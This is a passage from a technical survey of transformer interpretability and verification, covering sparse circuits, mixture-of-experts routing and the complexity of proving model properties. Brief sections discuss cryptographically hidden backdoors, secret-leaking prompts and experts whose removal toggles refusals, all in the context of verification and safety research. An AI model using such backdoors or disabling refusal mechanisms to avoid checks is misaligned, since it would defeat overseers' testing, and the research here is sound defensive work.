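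A third test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". If the two people always differ in gender, a circuit can choose the pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. Drori pruned the model using only sentences of this kind, then tested the circuits on sentences with two names of the same gender. The intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the circuits gave it almost none, because they relied on the opposite of the second person's gender.

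As Drori points out, these results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training. The replication replaced the values of removed nodes with zero, which Geng and colleagues found to be the least reliable replacement, whereas OpenAI used averages. Drori suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed about 100 nodes. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits also fall short of stricter tests, in which setting any irrelevant node to any value it normally takes must not disrupt the circuit.

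### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can study single weights without first choosing a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed individual feed-forward weights and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "the token is `import` or `from`".

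To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. If removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units, but removing it only where the rule doesn't apply raises the loss by 2, the rule recovers 80% of the weight's effect. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75%, its opposite recovered no more than 25%, and it applied to at most half of all tokens. The table shows how many nonzero weights had a rule that also passed on ten fresh samples of text.

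| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The dense and sparse story models share an architecture and training data, so sparsity probably caused the difference. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have a simple role that the rules could not express. The rules refer to particular tokens and their neighbours, so they cannot test, for instance, whether a phrase refers to a person. A rule also predicts only when a weight matters and does not explain what the weight does.

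The successful rules can be specific. One neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these weights matter for one-digit numbers, and others matter for two-digit or three-digit numbers.

### Keeping only a few neurons active

Weight-sparse models limit what each neuron can connect to. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, instead limit how many neurons can be active at once. Their models have five layers and learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each feed-forward layer computes

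$$\mathrm{output} = V_{\mathrm{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\max(0,\ V_{\mathrm{in}}x)\big)$$

where TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. In the main model, a layer has 8,192 neurons, of which at most 8 are active for any token. The layer's output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors.

To score each neuron, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe it from the texts that activate it most, then use the description to judge which of 20 new texts would activate it. Half of the new texts did, so guessing would give a score of 0.5.

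| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sparse neurons | 0.866 |
| Dense, equal loss | 0.605 |
| Dense, equal width | 0.667 |

Width alone explains little of the gain. But the score is high partly because the test is balanced. An average neuron in the sparse model is active for about one token in 1,000. If a description is right 87% of the time for both active and inactive tokens, more than 99% of the activations it predicts in running text will be false positives. The descriptions capture what the neurons respond to, but they are too imprecise to replace the neurons.

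The model's circuits are also small. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. It keeps 95% of that probability with only 11 feed-forward neurons left on, and 20% without those 11. Neurons in the first layer respond to "for", "something" and "to", others in the first two layers respond to hunger and to a named character, and later ones promote verbs, especially "eat". When the researchers set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" and "ate" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

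Among 15 further prompts, 14 had a circuit of at most 50 neurons that met the same standard, with a median of 12. The OpenAI circuits each cover a whole task, whereas each of these explains one prediction. They also contain only neurons. The model's 40 attention heads use ordinary softmax and keep running in full, so the circuit does not explain how "hungry" reaches the last position. Sparse attention would address that gap, but Korznikov and colleagues did not combine it with sparse neurons.

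They did measure how much sparsity costs. They trained 35 models with different widths and values of $K$ and fitted the loss with

$$L = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons per layer divided by the size of the token vectors, which is 256. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3%. Making the layers 2.3 times as wide would offset this, because $2.3^{0.038}$ is about equal to $8^{0.015}$. The formula fits these models well ($R^2 = 0.944$), but they are all tiny and trained on very simple text. Very wide layers also waste neurons. At 64 times the vector size and 8 active neurons, 23% of neurons were practically never active, compared with 3.5% in the main model.

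Because the model's neurons are known, they can be used to test other tools, as compiled programs can. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer. A sparse autoencoder is similar to a transcoder, but it rewrites a model's vectors as sums of a few features instead of imitating a layer. The transcoder's features matched the neurons' true output vectors better, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for the autoencoder's. This supports using a transcoder to trace features, though its features still only partly matched the real ones.

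### How a router chooses

In a mixture-of-experts model, many smaller networks, the experts, take the place of a feed-forward layer. A router decides which of them process each token. It multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix to get one score per expert, and the layer runs only the experts with the highest scores:

$$\mathrm{output} = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

$T$ is the set of chosen experts, and the $g_i$ are weights computed from the scores with softmax. This is top-$k$ attention with experts in place of positions. In each layer, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b routes each token to 4 of 32 experts, and OLMoE-1B-7B routes each token to 8 of 64.

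Designers adopted this structure to save computation. It might also make the model easier to read, if each expert had a clear job and the router's choices showed which job each token needs.

### Cleaner neurons inside experts

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, studied the question in toy models that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. In one comparison, a dense model had to compress 20 features into six dimensions, while a second model split the six dimensions equally among three experts and used one expert at a time. The dense model learned ten features and the experts learned eight. Any two features could interfere with each other in the dense model, but features in different experts could not. Among larger models of equal total size, superposition fell as the number of experts rose. The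 expert models' reconstructions were slightly worse than the dense model's, though the gap shrank with more experts.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 language models. They chose 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or elements of LaTeX, and trained simple classifiers to detect each one from the activity of one or a few neurons. Classifiers that used a single neuron often did badly in dense models, but in mixture-of-experts models they often did nearly as well as those that used more. The effect was stronger in models that use a smaller share of their experts. OLMoE, with about 1 billion active parameters, also did better than a 7-billion-parameter dense model from the same family.

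The comparison favours the experts in two ways. For each concept, the researchers used the best result from any layer and any expert, which gives OLMoE 1,024 candidates, while a dense model has only one per layer. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already partly sorted the tokens. The results show that most of these concepts have a clean neuron somewhere, but they don't show that most neurons are clean.

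Herbst and colleagues then labeled whole experts automatically. They concluded that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than covering broad subjects such as biology.

### Routing for unrelated reasons

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about the router. The study used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predict when a given expert will run, then sorted all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features would share one cluster if it had a single subject, and would fall into about 17 if they were random. On average, they fell into 11.3 clusters in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. One expert, for example, handles both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

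The paper gives two reasons why training might produce such combinations. Code and recipes rarely occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference, as unrelated features do in superposition. Training also penalises a router for using some experts more than others. If a batch of text covers few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts to use them evenly. This second reason seems weaker for OLMoE, whose batches of 4 million tokens presumably cover many subjects.

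The RouterInterp method describes an expert as a combination of such features. One language model writes the description, and a second uses it to predict whether the expert will run on a new passage. The table gives F1 scores.

| Basis of the explanation | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages where the expert has most effect (Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
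| Features that predict routing (RouterInterp) | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Herbst and colleagues had reported scores above 0.8 for most experts, but half of their test passages were positive. Always answering "yes" would score 0.67 on that test and only 0.26 on the harder one. Even the best explanations leave much of the routing unexplained. On gpt-oss-20b, a variant of RouterInterp with almost the same score was wrong more than half the time when it predicted that an expert would run.

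### How both findings can hold

An expert can contain neurons that each respond to a single concept and still have no single purpose. Suppose that one of its neurons responds only to preprocessor directives and another only to spices. Testing the neurons individually would find two clear concepts, but the expert as a whole could only be described as responding to "code directives or spices". The toy models are consistent with this, since Chaudhari and colleagues measured how features share space within experts and did not test whether the features routed to one expert belong together.

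The disagreement about whole experts is harder to resolve. Herbst and colleagues labelled each expert from passages where it had the largest effect, while Lasy and colleagues looked at what predicts its selection in general. An expert could have one dominant task and many smaller ones, and the first method would then find only the dominant one. On OLMoE, Lasy and colleagues found that 19% of the first method's labels were so narrow that they scored zero.

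The router's choice is as discrete as that of a hard-attention head, and the reason for it is just as hard to read. A log could record that a token went to expert 7, but the token went there because expert 7's score, a weighted sum of everything in the token's vector, exceeded most of the other experts' scores. A strong "spice" feature can produce that result, and so can a strong "directive" feature or several weaker ones together. All-or-nothing selection simplifies what happens after the choice, but the scores behind it are still sums over features in superposition.

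### An expert model built for reading

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) combined routing with sparse neurons to make experts easier to read. In their model, MoE-X, each expert uses the function $\max(0,x)$, which gives exact zeros, and the router picks the experts predicted to have the fewest active neurons.

Counting the active neurons exactly would require running every expert, which routing is meant to avoid, so the router estimates the number. It treats an expert's weights as random draws from a normal distribution, which makes the input to each neuron roughly normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. An expert with $D$ neurons then has an expected $D\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$ active neurons, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 2,048 neurons per expert, an expert with $\mu/\sigma = -1$ would have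 about 325 active neurons and one with $\mu/\sigma = -2$ about 47, so the router would pick the second. In tests, the estimates closely tracked the true numbers.

The researchers trained models on written records of chess games, where the known board positions can be used to check what neurons might represent. The reconstruction score measures how well the board can be recovered from the neurons.

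| Model | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| Dense | 0.608 |
| Ordinary experts | 0.734 |
| With the new router only | 0.740 |
| With $\max(0,x)$ only | 0.829 |
| With both (MoE-X) | 0.840 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary experts came from the sparse neurons, and the new router added little. The number of active neurons fell from about 4,091 of 4,096 to 166. But the activation function that makes the neurons sparse slightly lowered the dense model's score, so it seems to help only in combination with experts. On a second measure, how well single neurons detect facts about the board, MoE-X barely differed from ordinary experts (0.428 and 0.424).

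MoE-X also predicted ordinary text better than a GPT-2-sized model, with a perplexity of 19.4 compared with 22.8, though it used more parameters per token. A model with ordinary experts did better still, at 18.4. The MoE-X router's criterion, the fewest active neurons, is easy to state, but a reader cannot tell from it what the tokens sent to the same expert have in common.

### Compute costs and safety uses

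Sparse weights require by far the most computation of the options. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and these units cannot take advantage of zeros scattered at random. On Nvidia's H100, they perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Better software would narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues do not expect it to close and consider a frontier model of this kind infeasible.

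They propose using small sparse models to study large dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' vectors at every layer. They changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model from double to single and used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which then became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second experiment, on the end of a line of code, had a weaker effect. A developer could in principle build such a model for a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or refusal, and use it as part of a safety case. Nobody has yet shown that this works for these behaviours, which are much harder to define than the choice of quote mark.

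Sparse neurons add less overhead, at least in small models. The TinyStories model needed feed-forward layers eight times as wide as those of the dense model with equal loss. It must compute all 8,192 values to find the eight largest, so the inactive neurons save work only in the second half of the layer. However, a developer could monitor or suppress a concept directly at its neuron, without first training a sparse autoencoder. The hunger neuron is an example, though a safety team would need equally clean neurons for concepts more complex than those in children's stories.

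Large models already use expert routing because it saves computation, so any improvement in how clean their neurons are is a side benefit. The main lesson for safety is to avoid treating an expert as a module with one function. Lasy and colleagues cite work by Fayyaz and colleagues in which switching off a few experts reliably turned a model's refusals on or off. This shows that those experts take part in refusing, but they probably do many other things. Removing an expert because it handles a dangerous subject could therefore damage unrelated abilities and leave part of the dangerous knowledge in other experts.

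Using many more experts might give each a narrower role. Lasy and colleagues cite evidence that this makes routing easier to interpret, but it takes more experts than is efficient for the available compute. The evidence is also mixed, since in the chess experiments two versions of Monet, which has very many small experts, scored 0.528 and 0.482 on reconstruction, below the dense model's 0.608.

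## How hard it is to prove properties of hard-attention transformers

Researchers tested the circuits in the last two sections on samples of text, so they could have missed a rare input on which the model behaves differently. A proof would have to cover that input too. For models that accept or reject strings, many such proofs reduce to deciding either whether the model accepts at least one input (emptiness) or whether two models give the same answer on every input (equivalence).

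### From a safety property to emptiness

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, describe a model that should accept a text only if every keyword is directly followed by a permitted value. Suppose a filter approves records for publication, and the token `name` must always come right before the token `hidden`. The filter is unsafe if it approves even one record that breaks this rule. In Boolean RASP, a few lines added to the filter detect such records:

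```
P(i) := ▶j [ j < i, 1 ]     Q_name(j) : 0      (previous token is "name")
B(i) := P(i) and not Q_hidden(i)               (rule broken here)
F(i) := ▶j [ j < i, B(j) ]  1 : 0              (rule broken earlier)
Y(i) := Accept(i) and (B(i) or F(i) or Q_name(i))
```

`Accept` is the filter's output, and `Q_name(i)` in the last line detects a record that ends in `name`. The combined model is only slightly larger than the filter and accepts exactly the records that the filter wrongly approves, so the filter is safe if and only if the combined model accepts nothing. This method works only for rules that someone can write as a program, so it is better suited to rules about file formats and protocols than to a rule against misleading answers.

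Equivalence matters when a developer compresses a model, or extracts a program from it, and wants to know whether the result still gives the same answers. It reduces to emptiness too, because a third model can run both and accept exactly when their answers differ. Emptiness also reduces to equivalence, because a model accepts nothing exactly when it is equivalent to one that rejects everything.

### A small model that checks an enormous string

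Both questions are EXPSPACE-complete for unique-hard attention. This means they can be solved with memory exponential in the length of the model's description, and every other problem in EXPSPACE translates efficiently into each of them. Unlike many hardness results, this one does not depend on an unproved conjecture. Some EXPSPACE problems provably need more than polynomial time, so no algorithm can decide emptiness for all these models in polynomial time.

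Bergsträßer and colleagues build their proof on the four-bit counter from the first section, whose strings consist of 16 blocks such as `0101b#`. If $b_1$ to $b_4$ are the digits of one block from right to left, and $b'_1$ to $b'_4$ those of the next, the number has gone up by one exactly when

$$\bigvee_{k=1}^{4}\Big(\neg b_k \wedge b'_k \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{r<k}(b_r \wedge \neg b'_r) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{r>k}(b_r \leftrightarrow b'_r)\Big)$$

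One digit changes from 0 to 1, every digit to its right changes from 1 to 0, and every digit to its left stays the same. For example, this holds with $k=2$ when 0101 becomes 0110. With $N$ digits, the formula grows roughly as $N^2$, while the number of blocks grows as $2^N$.

Next, the counter starts again at 0000 after it reaches 1111. Each pass through the numbers forms a row, and a block's number gives its column. The model now also has to compare each letter with the letter in the same column of the previous row, 96 symbols earlier. A head can find it by giving each earlier # a score equal to the number of digits that match:

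$$s_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{4}\Big(b_k(i)\,b_k(j) + \big(1-b_k(i)\big)\big(1-b_k(j)\big)\Big)$$

If the current number is 0101, an earlier 0101 scores 4 and an earlier 0100 scores 3. Every earlier row contains a block that scores 4, and the head breaks ties to the right, so it selects the most recent one. With a 40-digit counter, the same kind of head would attend to a position about 46 trillion symbols back.

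A row can now represent the memory of a computer with $2^N$ cells, one letter per cell, and the next row can represent that memory one step later. Each step changes the memory in only one place, so rules about neighbouring letters are enough to check the step. The model accepts a string only if the string is a complete and correct record of a successful computation. Deciding whether the model accepts any string therefore requires deciding whether the computation can succeed, and this could be any computation that fits into exponential memory.

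One such computation treats its $2^n$ memory cells as the digits of a second counter and counts from all 0s to all 1s. This takes at least $2^{2^n}$ steps, and each step fills a row, while the transformer's size grows only polynomially with $n$. For $n = 10$, the shortest string the transformer accepts has more than $10^{308}$ symbols. It is therefore not equivalent to a transformer that rejects everything, but both give the same output on every string that anyone could write down.

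The problem is still decidable, meaning some algorithm always gives the right answer eventually. A unique-hard head copies one vector instead of blending many, so the numbers in the model fit in polynomially many bits, however long the input is. The scores can be larger, but the model uses them only to rank positions. Each number therefore has at most exponentially many possible values. Bergsträßer and colleagues use this to translate the transformer, layer by layer, into a formula of linear temporal logic that is at most exponentially longer. An older algorithm can then decide whether any string satisfies the formula, using memory polynomial in the formula's length.

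### The price of a short description

An equivalent description of the same family of transformers in another notation can be much longer. If a finite automaton accepts any string, it accepts one with fewer symbols than the automaton has states, so an automaton equivalent to the transformer for $n=10$ would need more than $10^{308}$ states. A temporal-logic formula can be much shorter than the automaton, because the shortest string that satisfies a formula may be exponentially longer than the formula.

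| Description of the same strings | Size as $n$ grows |
|---|---|
| Unique-hard transformer | polynomial |
| Formula of linear temporal logic | at least exponential |
| Recurrent network with fixed precision | at least exponential |
| Finite automaton | at least doubly exponential |

In the other direction, any temporal-logic formula converts into a transformer that is only polynomially larger. Bergsträßer and colleagues call this property succinctness.

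The result means that an exact translation of a model into logic may be far too long to read, even when the model works in simple steps. The choice of notation matters, since the counter has a short Boolean RASP program. Size is also a problem for verification. Checking an automaton for emptiness or equivalence takes only polynomial time in its size, but the automaton may be too large to build.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) reports this problem for models that generate text. It translates them into weighted automata, which assign each string a number instead of a yes or no. The translation has exponential complexity, and the paper gives this as a reason nobody has verified practical language models with automata.

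### When no algorithm exists

Emptiness is undecidable for some other kinds of attention, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every model. Sälzer and colleagues prove this for average-hard attention with position vectors that contain each position's number $i$ and the sum of the numbers up to $i$. These let the model divide a string into rows of length 1, 2, 3 and so on. The rows have no maximum length, so they can record a computation with unlimited memory, whereas the counter above limits each row to $2^N$ cells. The result holds even if the model's numbers have only about $\log n$ bits for an input of length $n$.

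Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, need only two layers, with no position vectors and no mask. Every head in their construction attends equally to all positions, so softmax and average-hard attention give the same weights. The key step is multiplication by repeated averaging. Take a string with three a's, two b's, six c's and an end marker, 12 symbols in all. Averaging gives the share of a's, 3/12. A feed-forward layer keeps this value at the b's and replaces it with 0 everywhere else, and a second average gives

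$$\frac{2 \times \frac{3}{12}}{12} = \frac{3 \times 2}{12^2}$$

Multiplying the share of end markers, 1/12, by the number of c's in the same way gives $6/12^2$. The two results are equal because $3 \times 2 = 6$. A model can therefore check whether the letter counts in its input solve a given polynomial equation. It accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether such a solution exists.

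A transformer with one layer of average-hard attention can check only linear inequalities between counts, and emptiness (whether it accepts any input) is decidable. The paper leaves the one-layer softmax case open.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) studies softmax models that use a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention. Emptiness (whether a model accepts any string at all) is undecidable for these models with two or more layers. If the model also rounds inside attention, a head can no longer average evenly over arbitrarily many positions, and emptiness becomes decidable. If such a model accepts any string, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the model's size. Exponential length is sometimes necessary, since a one-layer model with $p$ bits can require at least $2^p$ a's, which is 65,536 for 16 bits.

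Sälzer and colleagues had reached a similar result for models that round every number and whose position vectors repeat after a fixed period. Such models can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so a very long accepted string must contain a stretch that one could remove without changing the answer. This puts emptiness in NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

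| Attention | Conditions | Deciding emptiness |
|---|---|---|
| Unique-hard, ties to the right | strict future mask, no position vectors | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Unique-hard, ties to the left | strict future mask, no position vectors | in NEXPTIME |
| Softmax or average-hard | all numbers rounded, periodic position vectors | in NEXPTIME |
| Softmax | rounded except inside attention, two or more layers | undecidable |
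| Softmax or average-hard | no rounding, no mask or position vectors, two or more layers | undecidable |
| Average-hard | no rounding, no mask or position vectors, one layer | decidable |

Unique-hard attention therefore makes verification decidable without any limit on precision, because copying keeps the numbers small. This mathematical advantage probably matters little for deployed models, because real computers round every number, and rounding alone makes verification decidable for softmax models. The worst case for rounded softmax is even slightly better, since NEXPTIME lies inside EXPSPACE and theorists expect it to be smaller. Rightmost attention can find the most recent match, which gives it its extra power and also lets it check enormous counters.

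Decidable does not mean feasible in either case. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, give explicit lengths for softmax models with fixed precision, a strict mask and no position vectors. If two such models agree on every string up to length $C$, they agree on all strings. One formula for a sufficient length is

$$C = \binom{rL + |\Sigma|}{|\Sigma|}$$

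where $L$ is the number of layers in the larger model, $|\Sigma|$ is the number of symbols and $r$ is a constant that depends on the precision. With two symbols and $rL = 10$, $C$ is only 66, but there are about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ strings up to that length. An alternative formula contains the number of representable values raised to the power of the head's dimension plus one. For 16-bit numbers and the 64-dimensional heads of GPT-2 small, that factor is $2^{1040}$, or more than $10^{313}$.

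Henry and colleagues also give a statistical version, which requires the models to agree on most random strings up to a somewhat greater length. If the models disagree on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of these strings, they disagree on less than $3\varepsilon$ of the strings at any greater maximum length. This limits how common disagreements are but does not rule them out, and real prompts are not random strings.

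### Real inputs are bounded

An engineer might reply that nobody will ever enter a string of $10^{308}$ symbols. Every deployed model has a maximum input length, so a verifier could in principle run it on every possible input. But the number of inputs grows quickly. With 32 symbols and 10 positions there are

$$32^{10} = 2^{50} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{15}$$

inputs. At a million per second, checking them all would take about 36 years. A thousand machines could finish in two weeks, but twenty positions would give about $10^{30}$ inputs, which is out of reach for any number of machines. The model of Gross and colleagues that finds the largest of four numbers had only 16.8 million.

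A faster method than trying every input might exist for particular models, but probably not for all of them. Sälzer and colleagues prove that for their average-hard encoders, finding an accepted string up to a given length is NP-complete when difficulty is measured against that length. Running the model once is enough to check a proposed string, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in general. The problem is NEXPTIME-complete when difficulty is measured against the number of digits needed to write the maximum length.

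Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, apply the same distinction to language models that might reveal a secret. For prompts of bounded length and deterministic output, deciding whether some prompt causes a leak is NP-complete, and certifying that none does is co-NP-complete. A single leaking prompt proves that a model is unsafe, but no system of short, quickly checkable certificates can cover every safe model unless NP equals co-NP, which most theorists doubt. When the model samples its output and the guarantee limits the probability of a leak, the problem can become harder still, because checking even one prompt may require counting how many of the random choices lead to a leak.

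Testing only a sample of prompts leaves a considerable risk of missing failures. Feng and Stiller planted secrets in language models and recorded the response to every prompt in sets of 4,096. In 30 combinations of model and secret, at least one prompt caused a leak. A random sample of 256 prompts would be expected to miss every leak in 41% of these combinations. For one of 48 fine-tuned combinations, even the verdict from exhaustive testing changed depending on whether the software processed prompts in batches or one at a time. For the same reason, a proof about exact arithmetic might not apply to the deployed program.

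The engineer can also reply that these are worst cases. A trained model seems unlikely to contain a huge counter by accident, since small transformers failed to learn chains of two or three lookups. Bergsträßer and colleagues consider it an open question whether training can find such succinct solutions. They also call for trying methods from automated software and hardware verification on transformers.

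The worst case matters more if someone builds it on purpose. Feng and Stiller cite work by Draguns and colleagues on transformer backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a secret input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester who doesn't know the trigger cannot elicit these behaviours. A company that verifies a model from an untrusted supplier therefore can't assume the model is typical.

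Practical tools for verifying transformers remain limited. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that researchers have made substantial progress on verifying feed-forward networks, and compare their tools in an annual competition, but still largely cannot verify transformers. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) also reports that few researchers have addressed transformers. According to Sälzer and colleagues, the existing methods for transformers are incomplete, so they can fail to prove a true property. The undecidability theorems do not rule out incomplete methods, which may be good enough for a particular model.

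### Restrictions that make proofs cheaper

A designer could instead restrict the model so that the hard cases cannot occur, for example by breaking ties to the left under a strict future mask. The equivalent temporal-logic formula then needs only the operator "at some earlier position", and deciding whether any string satisfies such a formula is NP-complete rather than PSPACE-complete. The formula can still be exponentially long, so emptiness for these transformers is in NEXPTIME. But the restricted model can no longer read the previous symbol. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for other subclasses that cannot encode large counters, but do not identify one that can still read the previous symbol.

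Feng and Stiller found a much cheaper case, and it uses continuous weights. In the simplest version, one head reads the whole prompt, and the model leaks if the head's output plus a constant $\beta$ is positive. If token $i$ has unnormalised weight $b_i$ and value $v_i$, the condition is

$$\beta + \frac{\sum_i b_i v_i}{\sum_i b_i} > 0, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \sum_i b_i\,(v_i + \beta) > 0$$

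The weights are positive, so multiplying by their sum preserves the inequality. Each token now contributes a separate term, so the worst-case prompt has the token with the largest term at each position. If the last token determines the query, a verifier can repeat this calculation for each possible last token. With 32 symbols and 10 positions, the verifier computes fewer than 10,000 terms instead of checking $10^{15}$ inputs.

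The method also works if earlier layers mix information between nearby tokens. The running time grows exponentially with the number of tokens that can influence each value, so this number must grow no faster than logarithmically with prompt length. The model must also choose between two outputs by a linear rule, with no feed-forward layer or normalisation after the head.

The restriction to one global head is essential. With two heads in the same layer, the terms no longer separate because each head has its own denominator, and exact certification becomes co-NP-complete. The proof of this, however, relies on differences between outputs that can be exponentially small. With two global layers of one head each, certification is co-NP-complete even when those differences are much larger. Even small language models have many heads and layers that read the whole text, so they fall well outside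 the tractable case whether their attention is soft or hard.

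## Proving properties of particular circuits

Researchers often can't prove what a transformer does on every possible input, but they can try to prove that one trained model, or one circuit inside it, does a single task correctly on a specified set of inputs. The difficulty of such a proof depends largely on which arithmetic operations the model uses.

### What a solver can handle

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a list of logical and arithmetic conditions and searches for values that meet all of them. To prove a property of a network, a verifier writes the network's arithmetic as conditions and adds the negation of the property. Any values the solver finds are a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exist, the property holds for every input in the domain, even if there are infinitely many.

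For example, take the claim that a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 3 and the output $y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x-1)$ never gives a $y$ above 1. Each maximum has two linear cases, which makes four combinations. If both maxima are zero, $y$ is 0. If only $\max(0,x)$ is positive, $y$ equals $x$, which is then at most 1. If both are positive, $y = x - (x-1) = 1$. The remaining combination is impossible because it requires both $x \le 0$ and $x > 1$. The claim therefore holds for every real number in the range. For the false claim that $y$ never exceeds 0.9, the solver would return a counterexample such as $x = 0.95$.

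Each additional neuron doubles the number of combinations, and verifying such networks is NP-complete. Exponentials are harder still. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide any statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. He then asked whether this remains true when statements may also contain the exponential function. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, prove that this question is equivalent to whether an algorithm can verify every network with activation functions such as the sigmoid. Softmax over two positions is a sigmoid of the difference between their scores:

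$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}}$$

Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, give a new proof that this theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still describes decidability without that assumption as a conjecture.

Softmax is not the only obstacle in a transformer:

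| Part of the model | What the solver has to handle |
|---|---|
| A neuron that computes $\max(0,x)$ | two linear cases |
| Unique-hard attention over four positions | four cases, one per position |
| Sparsemax over four positions | 15 linear cases, one per possible set of survivors |
| Query-key scores | products of two unknowns |
| Layer normalisation | a square root and a division |
| Softmax | exponentials and a division |

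Sparsemax replaces only the last row. Its weights also multiply the values, which adds more products of unknowns. Unique-hard attention avoids those products because its weights are 0 or 1 in each case, but the solver still has to compare query-key scores to determine which case applies.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, ran into these limits with small sparsemax transformers that warn drivers when a car is about to leave its lane. They encoded sparsemax exactly with whole-number variables, but the problem still contained quadratic conditions, and they had to replace layer normalisation with a linear version. In their exact results, the transformers were generally more accurate than feed-forward networks of similar size but tended to tolerate smaller input changes.

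### Bounds for soft attention

Verifiers for softmax models usually compute bounds rather than exact results. They start from a range of inputs, such as all vectors within a small distance of a word's vector, and compute for each operation a range that is certain to contain its result. If even the worst value in the final range gives the right answer, the verifier has proved the property. If not, the model may still be right, in which case the failure is a false alarm.

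Products are one source of loose bounds. Suppose a query entry $q$ lies between 1 and 3 and a key entry $k$ between 2 and 4. Two linear expressions are never below the product in this range:

$$qk \le 4q + k - 4, \qquad qk \le 2q + 3k - 6$$

At $q=3$ and $k=2$ the product is 6, and the expressions give 10 and 6. At $q=1$ and $k=4$ the product is 4, and they give 4 and 8. Shi and colleagues' established method always uses the expression on the left. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, mix the two and use an optimiser to set the proportions for each product. They measured how far one word's vector could move before the proof failed, in models that classify the sentiment of sentences. The new bounds hardly helped with one layer, but with six layers the proven distance was up to 3.6 times as large as before.

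Softmax itself is another source. Suppose a head's three values are 0, 2 and 3, and each exponentiated score $e^{s}$ lies between 1 and 2. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, prove that the smallest possible output occurs when every score is at one end of its range, with the upper ends on the smallest values. This leaves only four candidates to compute:

$$\tfrac{0+2+3}{3} = 1.67, \quad \tfrac{0+2+3}{4} = 1.25, \quad \tfrac{0+4+3}{5} = 1.4, \quad \tfrac{0+4+6}{6} = 1.67$$

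The exact minimum is therefore 1.25. For small models that tell handwritten zeros from ones, computing the minimum exactly raised the share of correctly classified images with a proof from 20.3% to 77.8% when every pixel could change by 0.03. With all ten digits, the share rose from 0.1% to 1.2%. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that no method can do better if it knows only a separate range for each score, so further progress needs information about how the scores vary together.

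These proofs cover the neighbourhood of one input at a time and do not depend on knowing how the model works.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

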